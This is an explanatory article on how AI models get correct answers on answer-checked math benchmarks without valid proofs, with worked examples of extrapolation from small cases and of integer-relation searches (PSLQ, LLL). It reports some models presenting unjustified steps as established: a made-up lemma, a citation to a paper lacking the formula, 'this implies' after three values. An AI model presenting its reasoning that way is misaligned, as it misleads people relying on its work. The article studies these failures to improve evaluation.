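# Correct Final Answers Without Valid Derivations: How AI Models Reach Them and How to Tell

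## What a checked final answer shows and what it leaves out

Researchers compare the mathematical ability of AI models mainly through benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that every model attempts under the same rules. Many benchmarks in advanced mathematics ask for one definite answer, such as an integer or an exact formula. A program compares the model's answer with the one the problem's author supplied and marks it right or wrong. These problems are *answer-checked*, meaning that only the final answer affects the mark.

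Mathematicians accept an answer once someone has proved it, whereas an answer-checked test requires only that the answer be correct. There are many ways to reach a correct number without proving anything about it, so how much a correct answer shows about a model depends on how the model reached it, which the test doesn't assess.

### Why the tests ask for short answers

The main reason is that grading a proof takes an expert in the right field, and such experts are few and busy. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought thirty expert reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. A program can check the same number of short answers in moments, and repeat this for every new model. This difference affects the size of the tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists the problem sets recently added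 to MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. The sets that require written proofs have between 6 and 12 problems each, while the largest answer-checked set has 168. Short answers also avoid most grading disputes, such as whether a proof has a gap.

FrontierMath is the best-known test of this kind for hard mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of it. In October 2025 it had 350 problems in four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Tiers 1–3 ranged from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 added fifty exceptionally hard research-level problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI has published only twelve, so the rest are unlikely to have been in models' training data.

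Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, typically an integer or an exact symbolic expression. Epoch's software runs the function and awards 1 point or 0. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation earns no points.

Tier 4 shows most clearly what this format leaves out. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Tier 4 authors typically spend some weeks on a small piece of research in their own field and then compress the outcome into one question that a program can mark. The research produces a theorem with an argument behind it, but the program checks only a value.

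The current version of FrontierMath, which Epoch released on 12 June 2026, has 338 problems (295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 to announce the model of that name, reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, against 83.0% for the company's previous model. According to henry, AI models have now answered every Tier 4 problem correctly at least once. With scores this close to 100%, the number of correct answers no longer separates the best models very well, and how they reach those answers is more interesting.

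A mark of "correct" also means only that the model's answer matches the answer key. Epoch's June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the error was in the stored answer, a model with a flawless proof would have scored zero on that problem.

### What counts as a derivation

A *valid derivation* is a chain of steps that establishes the answer, with each step backed by a proof, a correct citation or an exhaustive computation. If a question reduces to a million cases, a program that checks them all settles it, even if the check gives little insight, but checking the first million of infinitely many cases settles nothing about the rest. A step can also cite a known theorem, as long as the theorem exists, applies to the case and appears at the cited location.

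An *unjustified step* is a claim that the answer depends on and that has none of these three supports, though it may well be true. A *false positive* is a solution marked "correct" for its answer although its derivation is not valid. The term comes from diagnostic testing and can mislead here, because "false" refers to the inference that the reasoning is sound, not to the answer, which is right.

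False positives vary in severity. In the mildest, the model leaves a true step unproved. This happened with the sixth problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students in which graders mark full written proofs. Contestants had to find, in effect, the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take when f is a function on the rational numbers that satisfies a certain either-or equation. The answer is 2, and a full solution needs both an example of a function that gives two values and a proof that no function gives more. Epoch AI gave the problem ten times to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that uses an unusual amount of computation on each question. The model answered 1 in the first nine tries. In the tenth it found a valid example with two values, but for the proof it made up a slightly different result and wrote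 that it could only assume this implied what it needed. The claim it needed is true, but without a proof of it, half of the solution was missing.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, models had collectively solved three of its fifty problems, and henry reports that even those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Such a gap may be minor enough for an expert to fill in one line, or the assumption may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

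A false step can also leave the rest of a solution intact. Suppose a solution for the least value of x² − 6x + 11 starts from the claim that every continuous function has a derivative. It then sets the derivative 2x − 6 to zero, uses the fact that the curve opens upwards, and gets the value 2 at x = 3. The claim is false, since |x| is continuous but has no derivative at 0. But this quadratic does have a derivative, so a reader can replace the general claim with that fact and keep everything else. An audit should still record the error, because the same claim could lead to a wrong answer on another problem.

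In the worst case, the text before a correct answer does not lead to it, so there is no argument to repair. Deep Think's work on another problem from the same olympiad is a clear example, and the problem is elementary enough to follow to the end.

### Turbo the snail

A board has 2024 rows and 2023 columns. One monster hides in each row except the first and the last, and no column contains more than one monster. Turbo the snail starts in any cell of the first row and moves between cells that share a side, trying to reach the last row. Stepping on a monster ends the attempt and sends Turbo back to the first row. The monsters never move, and Turbo remembers every cell it has visited. What is the smallest n for which Turbo has a strategy that guarantees reaching the last row by the nth attempt?

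There are 2022 monsters and 2023 columns, so exactly one column is empty. Going straight down one column after another is therefore guaranteed to succeed by attempt 2023, but the correct answer is 3.

Two attempts are too few. The first cell that Turbo enters in row 2 may contain that row's monster. On the second attempt, Turbo has to enter row 3 from a safe cell in row 2, so the first cell it enters in row 3 is in a different column from the first monster. The rules therefore allow that cell to contain row 3's monster.

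Epoch AI also gave Deep Think this problem ten times, and the model answered 3 in four of those runs. Each time, it proposed sending Turbo down two adjacent columns and argued that some third attempt must succeed, but never described that attempt. Epoch judged the reasoning completely incorrect. The plan works if the monsters in the two columns are not diagonally adjacent, because Turbo can zigzag between them, but it fails if they are.

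Suppose Turbo goes down column 1000 and meets a monster in row 1000, then goes down column 1001 and meets one in row 1001. Turbo can now be certain that the other cells of those two columns are safe, and the other cells of those two rows, along with the whole of the top and bottom rows. The trouble is that these cells form two separate regions:

- The upper region consists of the top row, the parts of the two columns above their monsters, and the parts of rows 1000 and 1001 to the right of their monsters.
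- The lower region consists of the bottom row, the parts of the two columns below their monsters, and the parts of rows 1000 and 1001 to the left of their monsters.

No cell of one region shares a side with a cell of the other. The regions touch at several corners, but Turbo cannot move diagonally. To get across, it has to step on some cell it knows nothing about, and the first such cell may contain a monster. The third attempt might succeed, but the problem requires a guarantee that it will.

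A strategy that works uses the fact that once Turbo has found a column's monster, every other cell in that column is safe. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along row 2 from one end until it meets that row's monster, in some column c.

If column c is not at the edge of the board, Turbo next goes down column c − 1 to row 3, steps sideways into column c, just below the monster, and follows that column to the bottom. The only cell on this path that could hold a monster is the one in row 3 of column c − 1. If it does, row 3 has no other monster, so on the third attempt Turbo makes the same detour through column c + 1.

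If the monster in row 2 is at the edge, take it to be in column 1 (the other edge is a mirror image). Turbo now uses its second attempt to descend a staircase. It starts in column 2, goes down to row 2, then one cell right, one down, one right, one down, and so on towards the bottom right-hand corner. If it meets no monster, it reaches the last row. If it meets one, in row i, then it already knows a safe way into row i on the left of that monster:

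- If Turbo was moving right when it hit the monster, the cell it had just left is such a place.
- If Turbo was moving down, it had come through the cell diagonally up and to the left of the monster. The cell directly below that one is in row i and safe, because row i has only one monster.

On the third attempt, Turbo enters row i this way, walks left to column 1, and goes down column 1 to the bottom. Row i's monster is behind it and column 1's monster is above it in row 2, so no monster blocks its path.

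None of this appears in Deep Think's four correct answers. In another four of the ten tries, the model answered 2022, planning to go down the 2021 middle columns and then win on the last attempt. Epoch AI notes that this can be a real improvement on 2023, although the model never proved it. Checking only the final answer would have scored the model at 40%, with full marks for the four tries that had no workable strategy and none for the four that had the start of one. Epoch required a proof, as the olympiad does, and counted no solutions in ten.

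No one can be certain how Deep Think arrived at 3. The problem and its solution were public before the model's training data ended, so it may have memorized the answer. For this reason, Epoch treated any success on the problem as evidence, at most, that the model could reproduce known results. A model might also guess a small number like 3 after inferring that the question would hardly be worth asking if the answer were 2023.

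### Five routes to a correct answer

A model is very unlikely to produce a correct twelve-digit integer, or a correct formula with several constants, by luck. So if it gets a well-made answer-checked problem right, something in its work led to the correct answer, unless the answer had leaked. But a method can lead to the correct answer on a given problem without proving anything, and this commonly happens in five ways.

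- **Small cases.** The model computes the quantity for small inputs, fits a formula and applies it to the input in the question, as Deep Think sometimes did on a variant of a published FrontierMath sample problem.
- **Numerical recognition.** The model calculates the answer to many decimal places and looks for an exact expression that matches them.
- **Symmetry or genericity.** The model assumes that the best arrangement is a symmetrical one, or that the object in question behaves like a typical object of its kind.
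- **Conjectures.** The model takes as a premise a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved.
- **Recall.** The model recognizes the problem, or one close to it, as a known result and gives the answer without establishing that the result applies.

When a shortcut works, the model submits the same answer it would have submitted after a proof, so a program that checks only the answer cannot tell which one the model used. FrontierMath uses problems designed to resist guessing, which makes a shortcut less likely to succeed, but when one does succeed, the answer still doesn't show that the model used it.

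People who read a model's solution can often tell how it reached the answer. Jonathan Novak, who wrote a Tier 4 problem that Deep Think solved, told Epoch AI that the model's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. Jay Pantone wrote the last Tier 4 problem to remain unsolved by any model. henry reports Pantone's view that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution came quite close to the intended one. These are good reasons to think the models did more than find a lucky number, but they come from mathematicians who looked at the solutions. A successful numerical shortcut would have earned the same single point.

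## Extrapolating a formula from small cases

Many answer-checked problems ask for a quantity at one large input, such as the number of graphs of some kind with size 10,000. A program can't list all the objects at that size, but it can usually count them at sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Small-case extrapolation* means fitting a formula to these small-case values and assuming it also holds at the large input. If the formula is right, the answer is right, even if nobody knows why the formula holds.

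Mathematicians also extrapolate formulas from small cases, as a first step. In *Guessing with Little Data*, Kauers and Koutschan (2022) treat the fitted formula as a hypothesis that other methods may then confirm. When a test checks only the final answer, a correct hypothesis gets full marks without that confirmation.

### The procedure

1. Compute the quantity for as many small inputs as time allows, usually by brute force.
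2. Take the differences between neighbouring values, then the differences of those differences. If a row becomes constant, a polynomial fits. The sums of squares 1, 5, 14, 30, 55 have differences 4, 9, 16, 25, then 5, 7, 9, then 2, 2, which points to a cubic.
3. If the differences never settle, look for a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each value from the ones just before it. For 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, try a(n) = p·a(n−1) + q·a(n−2). The values 15 and 56 require 15 = 4p + q and 56 = 15p + 4q, so p = 4 and q = −1. If constant coefficients don't work, try coefficients that are polynomials in n.
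4. Search for the values in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database that often lists formulas along with the numbers.
5. Test the formula on values that played no part in the fit. Here 4 × 56 − 15 = 209, as it should be.
6. Evaluate the formula at the input in the question.

A model that can run Python can do all of these steps quickly. Only step 5 could show that the formula is wrong, and the strength of that test depends on how many values are left over.

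### How many values a fit uses up

A polynomial of degree 4 has five coefficients, and for any five numbers there is a polynomial of degree at most 4 that takes those values at n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Since this is as true of random numbers as of terms from a real pattern, a perfect fit to five values is no evidence that the polynomial is the right formula. If a polynomial has k free coefficients, value k + 1 is the first that can test it.

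Recurrences use up more values than their coefficients suggest, because they also need starting values. Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda (2022), in *Ansatz in a Nutshell*, a guide to these methods, give the thresholds for three common forms:

| Form of the fit | Values used up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree d | d + 1 | A quartic uses 5 |
| Recurrence of order r with constant coefficients | 2r | Order 2 uses 4 |
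| Recurrence of order r whose coefficients are polynomials in n of degree d | (r + 1)(d + 2) − 2 | Order 2 and degree 1 uses 7 |

An example from Kauers and Koutschan shows what can happen below the threshold. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 9, 23, 65 gives the running totals of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), which count many kinds of object in combinatorics. Number its terms from a(0) = 1. Both of these recurrences fit all six values:

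- (4n + 6)·a(n) − (5n + 9)·a(n+1) + (n + 3)·a(n+2) = 0
- (15n + 2)·a(n) − (14n − 1)·a(n+1) + (3n − 1)·a(n+2) = 0

The upper recurrence correctly gives 197 as the next term. The lower one gives 2149/11, or about 195.4, which is impossible for a sum of whole numbers. Kauers and Koutschan list this among several ways to tell a true recurrence from a wrong guess. A true recurrence for a whole-number sequence keeps producing whole numbers and tends to have short coefficients, while a wrong guess usually produces fractions and has long coefficients.

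With plenty of spare values, the method is very reliable. Kauers and Koutschan write that they virtually never see a wrong guess in large examples. A program in *An Experimental Mathematics Approach to Several Combinatorial Problems* (2020) looks for a constant-coefficient recurrence of order d only if it has more than 2d + 2 values. That leaves at least three for testing, and the accompanying text calls a recurrence that passes "extremely likely" to hold in general, which is good enough for a model that only has to submit a number.

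### Dividing a circle

In a well-known example of this method failing, every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight chord, and no three chords cross at the same place inside the circle. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the chords divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again would give 32 regions for n = 6, but there are only 31.

Doubling the last term of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gives 32 as the next term, but the method of finite differences gives 31. The rows of differences are 1, 2, 4, 8; then 1, 2, 4; then 1, 2; and then 1. If the last row stays at 1, the row above it continues with 3, the next with 7, the next with 15, and the sequence itself with 16 + 15 = 31. This is equivalent to fitting a polynomial of degree 4 to the five terms.

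Both formulas fit all five values perfectly, but neither has been justified so far. Doubling is wrong, because six points give 31 regions, not 32, yet it has more values left over to test it than the quartic does. It needs only two values, to set the starting value and the multiplier, and then correctly predicts 4, 8 and 16. The quartic needs all five, which leaves none to test it. The error from doubling soon becomes enormous. For 100 points, doubling gives about 6.3 × 10²⁹ regions, while the correct number is 3,926,176.

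To prove the right formula, draw the chords one at a time. A new chord that crosses m earlier chords consists of m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. So every chord adds one region for itself and one for each crossing it makes. The circle starts as a single region. There are C(n,2) chords, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,4) crossings, because any four points on the circle produce exactly one crossing, between the two diagonals of their quadrilateral. The number of regions is therefore

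1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4).

The proven formula also explains the powers of two. It equals the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle, counting the single 1 at the top as row 0. A full row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and up to n = 5 the row has no more than five entries, so the formula includes them all. At n = 6 the row has six entries, and the formula leaves out the last one, which is 1.

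Now suppose a test asks for the number of regions with 100 points. A model that computes five values, extends the differences and submits 3,926,176 gets full marks. Its solution depends entirely on one unjustified step, the claim that the fourth differences stay constant.

### The stack-sorting problem

Deep Think used this approach on a variant of a published FrontierMath sample problem. The problem concerns partly sorting a list with a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. The procedure takes the numbers from left to right. Before placing a number on the stack, it moves any smaller numbers from the top of the stack to the output. When the list runs out, it moves the remaining numbers to the output, starting from the top. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2, 4, which still has one *descent* (a place where the next number is smaller), between 3 and 2.

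According to Epoch AI, a solver has to recognize this procedure and realize that the question is about descents. The solver must then recall or rederive a formula that Defant published in 2020, and the rest is straightforward computation. In some runs, Deep Think recalled the formula. In the example Epoch shows, the model credited it to a paper from 2000 that doesn't contain it, and named the right paper only when asked.

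In other runs, Deep Think tried to derive the formula from scratch. It succeeded only when it calculated the quantity for small n and guessed the formula from the results. Such calculations take little compute, since a list of eight numbers has only 40,320 possible orders. Epoch found the computation impressive but noted that the model avoided developing a deeper understanding of the subject. A reader can repair the run with the wrong citation by looking up the right paper, but the run with the guess gives no pointer to a proof, so a reader who doesn't already know the literature would have to find one.

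Epoch says this problem is more straightforward than the ones it wants even for FrontierMath's lower tiers, and that it designs the benchmark's problems to resist extrapolation. So this case shows that a model does use extrapolation when it works, but it doesn't show how often extrapolation works on the benchmark itself.

### Counting stable graphs

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) describe in *IMProofBench* how several models computed small cases of the same problem for different purposes. IMProofBench is a private set of research-level problems. A model first writes a full solution, which the problem's author grades from 0 to 3, and then answers follow-up questions that a program marks.

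The problem is to find a formula for N(g), the number of different *stable graphs* of genus g with exactly three edges. Stable graphs appear in algebraic geometry. A stable graph is a connected graph, possibly with loops and repeated edges, in which every vertex has a non-negative integer label and every vertex labelled 0 has at least three edge-ends. The genus is the sum of the labels plus the number of independent cycles (edges minus vertices plus one). The follow-up questions are to find N(3), N(8) and N(10,000), which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

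Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed N(2), N(3) and N(4) as 2, 9 and 21, then asserted that these values implied a quadratic formula. A quadratic has three coefficients, so one fits any three values, and the fit did not test the claim. Computing N(5) would have exposed the error, because the quadratic through these points, (5g² − 11g + 6)/2, gives 38 at g = 5 and the true count is 34.

GPT-5 started with the structure of the problem. A connected graph with three edges has one of ten shapes, with at most four vertices. For each shape, the task is to count the ways to share the rest of the genus among the vertices as labels, counting two ways as one if a symmetry of the shape turns one into the other. Sharing a total among four vertices gives a polynomial of degree 3, and fewer vertices give a lower degree. Symmetries that swap two vertices make the count depend on whether g is even or odd, and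 those that rotate three vertices make it depend on the remainder when g is divided by 3. The answer must therefore be a cubic in g whose coefficients may depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6.

GPT-5 identified this form from theoretical considerations, and only then fitted a separate polynomial to computed values for each remainder. It also found that g = 2 needs separate treatment. The general formula gives 3 there instead of 2, because one of the ten shapes, a single vertex with three loops, has genus 3 and can't occur when g = 2. The author gave the solution full marks, and Schmitt and colleagues note that the author had solved the problem the same way.

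Grok 4 reached an expression for N(g) in a single reasoning step, whose details its developer, xAI, does not reveal. It computed the first values and searched for them in the OEIS, presumably hoping for a simpler formula, but found nothing, so its answer didn't depend on this shortcut. It submitted a brief sketch with its original expression, which still contained a sum over g − 2 terms and so was not the closed formula that the problem asked for. The submission earned 2 out of 3. In a second run, its solution was mostly correct, with small errors in one term.

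A model could also find N(10,000) without using any graph theory. From g = 3 onwards, the counts satisfy a constant-coefficient recurrence of order 8, which takes 16 values to fit. A model that counted the graphs for g = 3 to 22 could fit the recurrence to the first 16 counts, check it on the other four and run it up to g = 10,000. The program that marks the follow-up questions would accept the result. Only the graded solution would show that the model had used a different method from GPT-5's.

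### Patterns that fail late

The circle pattern breaks at the sixth value, and a careful model would compute at least that many. Other patterns last much longer.

The Borwein integrals are named after David and Jonathan Borwein, who studied them. The integral of sin(x)/x over the whole real line is π. Multiplying the integrand by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the integral equal to π, and it stays π as further factors with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in place of 3 are included one by one. The eighth integral, which includes the factor for 15, is smaller than π by a fraction of about 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, so rounding to nine decimal places hides the difference. *Integration by differentiation* (2016) gives its exact value. Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, report that the shortfall first turned up in a numerical calculation and looked like a software bug.

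They explain the break with a random walk. A walker starts at 0 and takes a first step of random length up to 1 in either direction, then one of up to 1/3, then up to 1/5, and so on. Each integral equals 2π times the probability density of finding the walker back at 0. After the first step this density is 1/2 everywhere between −1 and 1, which gives π. Each later step blurs the edges of this flat region, and the blur spreads inwards by at most the step's maximum length. The density at 0 stays the same until the blur reaches it, which can happen only once the maximum lengths of the later steps add up to more than 1. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/13 is about 0.955, and adding 1/15 takes it to about 1.022.

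If the integrand also contains a factor cos(x), the integral equals π/2 for the first 56 products and drops below it at the 57th, because the sum must now exceed 2 before the value changes. The first case fixes the constant, and the guess "always π/2" then passes 55 tests even though it is false.

Some patterns in number theory hold for even longer before they fail. In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011), calculations up to x = 1500 supported the idea. Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Tanaka later found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257.

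The Mertens conjecture is similar, but leaves out numbers that are divisible by a square larger than 1. Among the remaining numbers up to x, M(x) is the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. In 1897 Mertens computed M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that it always stays between −√x and √x for x > 1. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026) recounts that von Sterneck continued the tables and proposed a stronger bound of ½√x beyond x = 200. That bound fails near 7.76 × 10⁹. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the original conjecture in 1985 without producing a counterexample.

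Nobody has found a counterexample since. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) cites a bound showing that the size of M(x) never exceeds 0.571√x for x from 33 to 10¹⁶. Kotnik and van de Lune extrapolated from the peaks of M(x)/√x and conjectured that the first counterexample lies near exp(5.15 × 10²³). *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) shows that this estimate was far too high by proving that there is a counterexample below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), though that bound still allows a number with more than 10¹⁸ digits.

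The last of these patterns compares π(x), the number of primes up to x, with li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x, which approximates it. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) reports that Gauss found li(x) to be larger for every x from 2 to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always is. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)* (2025) reports that li(x) remains larger at least up to 10¹⁹. The first known reversal is near 1.39 × 10³¹⁶, though there may be earlier ones. The swings that Littlewood found grow with a factor log log log x, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, so checking a trillion more values makes almost no difference for a pattern that depends on such a factor.

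The mathematician Richard Guy's general explanation for early coincidences, which he jokingly called "the strong law of small numbers", is that there are too few small numbers for the many uses we make of them. Many unrelated rules therefore agree on the first few cases. For instance, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime for the primes p = 2, 3, 5 and 7, but for p = 11 it is 2047 = 23 × 89. Small cases also mislead in the tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad.

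Some of these failures are more relevant to what models do than others. The conjectures of Pólya, Mertens and Gauss are inequalities about erratic quantities, whereas a model usually fits an exact formula to a count. An exact formula is much less likely to match by accident if it also agrees with dozens of values that weren't used to fit it. The circle and the Borwein integrals are more relevant because the guess is an exact value. In both cases the pattern holds until some quantity passes a limit that the early values do not reveal.

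### What turns a fit into a proof

More data would not have proved any of these patterns correct. A proof that the quantity has a certain form can settle such a question, because a finite number of values then determines the quantity completely.

For a polynomial, the missing fact is a bound on the degree. Let S(n) = 1² + 2² + ... + n². The difference S(n+1) − S(n) is (n+1)², a polynomial of degree 2, so S(n) is a polynomial of degree at most 3, and four values determine it. The cubic through 0, 1, 5 and 14 at n = 0, 1, 2, 3 is n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, which proves the formula for S(n). Without the bound, the same calculation would be a guess. In the stable-graph problem, the argument about shapes and symmetries provides the bound. Each of the six cubics has four coefficients, so 24 values, four for each remainder, are enough to prove the formula from g = 3 onwards.

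For a recurrence, the missing fact is a bound on the order. Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda give the example of n²/4 rounded down, which satisfies a constant-coefficient recurrence of order 4. By a general theorem, its square satisfies one of order at most 4 × 4 = 16. Suppose we guess a simpler recurrence, of order 8, for the square. The difference between the two sides of the guessed recurrence, as a sequence in n, also satisfies the recurrence of order at most 16. If that difference is zero for n = 0 to 15, it is zero for every later n, so sixteen checks prove the guess.

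Someone can also guess first and find the proof afterwards. *The art of algorithmic guessing in gfun* (2022), a guide to a software package for this work, fits a recurrence of order 2 to 51 terms of a sequence and warns that the recurrence is certain only for those terms. The guide then shows that any sequence obeying the guessed recurrence also obeys a recurrence of order 3 already proved for the original sequence, so if the two sequences agree in their first three terms, they agree in all later ones. Induction is the simplest version of this method. Checking that the formula for S(n) gives 0 at n = 0 and grows by (n+1)² from n to n + 1 proves the formula, however it was found.

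Sometimes a general formula isn't needed, because a program can count every case for the input in the question or run a proved recurrence up to that input.

### Signs of an unproved fit

Computation in a solution is therefore suspicious only when the solution goes beyond the computed cases without justification. If the question asks about n = 10,000, the program stops at n = 12 and the next line gives a general formula, the solution has to explain where the formula came from, because the computation alone didn't produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "this implies" after three values clearly leaves out that explanation, as do phrases such as "the pattern continues" or "this matches the OEIS entry". An OEIS entry can support a valid derivation if it cites a proof and the solution shows that the two sequences are the same, but agreement on ten terms doesn't show that.

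A reader can test a solution by crossing out every computed value and seeing what still supports the formula. GPT-5's stable-graph solution would lose its coefficients, which anyone could recompute, but keep its argument for a cubic with period 6. An extrapolated solution would have no support left. If the solution reports its data, the reader can also check whether it has more values than were needed to fit the formula. Extra values make the formula more credible but don't prove it, and without them it is untested.

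Exceptions also help distinguish a derived formula from a fitted one. A derivation usually explains why the formula starts at g = 3 rather than g = 2, whereas a model that fitted the formula to small cases either misses the exception or excludes g = 2 without giving a reason.

An extrapolated formula is hardest to spot when the final text states it without showing the small cases. Schmitt and colleagues found that models' mistakes often consist of a single unsupported claim, stated with confidence and sometimes attributed to a "well-known result". They also saw different models arrive independently at the same shortcut, which can look like confirmation. Such agreement is expected with extrapolation, because two models that compute the same six values and try the same kinds of formula will usually settle on the same one, whether or not it is correct.

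## Identifying a closed form from a numerical value

Extrapolation requires smaller versions of a problem that a solver can compute. Many problems have none because they ask for the exact value of a single real number, such as an integral. A solver can still compute the number to many decimal places and look for a *closed form*, a finite expression in agreed constants and functions, that matches those decimals. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is about 1.6449340668, and a solver who recognizes this as π²/6 can submit the right answer without knowing why it is right.

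### A relation between three numbers

Most searches of this kind look for an *integer relation* between real numbers x₁, ..., xₙ, which means integers a₁, ..., aₙ, not all zero, for which a₁x₁ + ... + aₙxₙ = 0. If x₁ is the number to be identified and a₁ isn't zero, solving for x₁ expresses it in terms of the others. The same search can find other kinds of formula. A relation between 1, x, x² and x³ makes x a root of a cubic, and a relation between logarithms gives a product of powers.

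An example comes from HorizonMath, a benchmark of mostly unsolved problems that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe. One problem asks for a closed form of

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz ≈ 1.774250423.

Here K(m) and E(m) are the complete elliptic integrals, the integrals of 1/√(1 − m sin²θ) and √(1 − m sin²θ) from θ = 0 to π/2. The integral comes from a calculation in mathematical physics, and the paper that derived it gave no closed form.

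Suppose a solver guesses that the answer involves K and E at m = 1/2, where K ≈ 1.854074677 and E ≈ 1.350643881. Subtracting smaller numbers from larger ones, as in Euclid's algorithm, gives:

- K − I₀ = 0.079824254
- I₀ − E = 0.423606542
- E − 3(I₀ − E) = 0.079824254

The first and last results agree to every decimal shown. Setting them equal gives 2I₀ − 4E + K = 0, or I₀ = 2E − K/2. This closed form is correct, but nothing so far proves it.

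### How PSLQ and LLL find relations

Plain subtraction always finds a relation between two numbers if one exists, but it can miss a relation among three or more. PSLQ, an algorithm that Ferguson and Bailey introduced in 1992, selects subtractions in a way that prevents this. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection*, by Bailey and Broadhurst, sets out the steps. The program keeps a list y, which starts as the given constants scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A table B of integers records how each current entry of y is built from the original constants. The program chooses each step using another table, H, which has n rows and n − 1 columns for n constants. At the start, the columns of H are perpendicular to the vector of constants, and H has zeros above its diagonal.

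1. **Reduce.** Subtract whole-number multiples of the upper rows of H from the lower ones, so that the entries below the diagonal become small. Make the matching changes to y and B.
2. **Swap.** Weight the diagonal entries of H by powers of a constant (about 1.155), which favours the lower rows. Find the largest weighted entry and swap its row with the next one down. Swap the matching entries of y and columns of B.
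3. **Restore the shape.** If the swap has left a non-zero entry above the diagonal, rotate two columns of H to remove it. Then reduce again.
4. **Test.** If some entry of y is zero to within the working precision, the matching column of B is the relation. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The entries of y shrink gradually until a relation appears. At that point, one of them suddenly drops to the level of rounding error. Bailey and Broadhurst use the size of this drop to measure confidence in the relation. If the smallest entry is 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller than the largest, the relation is almost certainly real.

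Even when PSLQ finds no relation, it gives a lower bound on the length of any that exists, where length means the square root of a₁² + ... + aₙ². After each round, this bound is 1 divided by the largest diagonal entry of H. *Extending the PSLQ Algorithm to Algebraic Integer Relations* (2018) notes that the algorithm never stops by itself if no relation exists, so the user ends the search once the bound is large enough. Bailey and Broadhurst report such a result for ζ(5), the sum of 1/k⁵ over all positive integers k. ζ(2), ζ(3) and ζ(4) were each known to equal a fraction times a fast-converging series. For ζ(5), PSLQ showed that if the corresponding factor is a root of a polynomial of degree 25 or less with integer coefficients, the length of the coefficient vector is more than 2 × 10³⁷.

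The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, solves a more general problem. It takes a *lattice*, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and looks for short vectors in it. To use it on I₀, multiply the three constants by a million, round them, and form the vectors

(1, 0, 0, 1774250), (0, 1, 0, 1350644), (0, 0, 1, 1854075).

Twice the first vector minus four times the second plus the third is (2, −4, 1, −1). The first three entries are the coefficients of the relation, and the last is a small rounding error. LLL finds this vector by repeatedly subtracting rounded multiples of one vector from another and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Its length is less than 5, while the shortest vector in a lattice of this size is normally about 100 long. Chance rarely produces a vector that short, so the relation stands out.

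### How many digits a relation needs

With enough constants and large enough coefficients, a search can match any number. Bailey and Broadhurst therefore give the rule that finding a relation with coefficients of up to d digits between n constants requires knowing the constants to at least n × d digits. They attribute the rule to information theory, since n coefficients of d digits contain n × d digits of information. It also follows from counting chance matches.

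If each of the n integer coefficients runs from −10ᵈ to 10ᵈ, there are 10ⁿᵈ combinations, ignoring small factors, and their values lie in a range about 10ᵈ wide. Neighbouring values are therefore about 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵈ apart on average, and some false combination will come about that close to zero by chance. If the constants are known to p digits, multiplying them by the coefficients gives a total error of about 10ᵈ⁻ᵖ. A true relation stands out only if this error is smaller than the closest false combination's distance from zero, which requires p > nd. In practice, PSLQ needs about 15% more digits than that.

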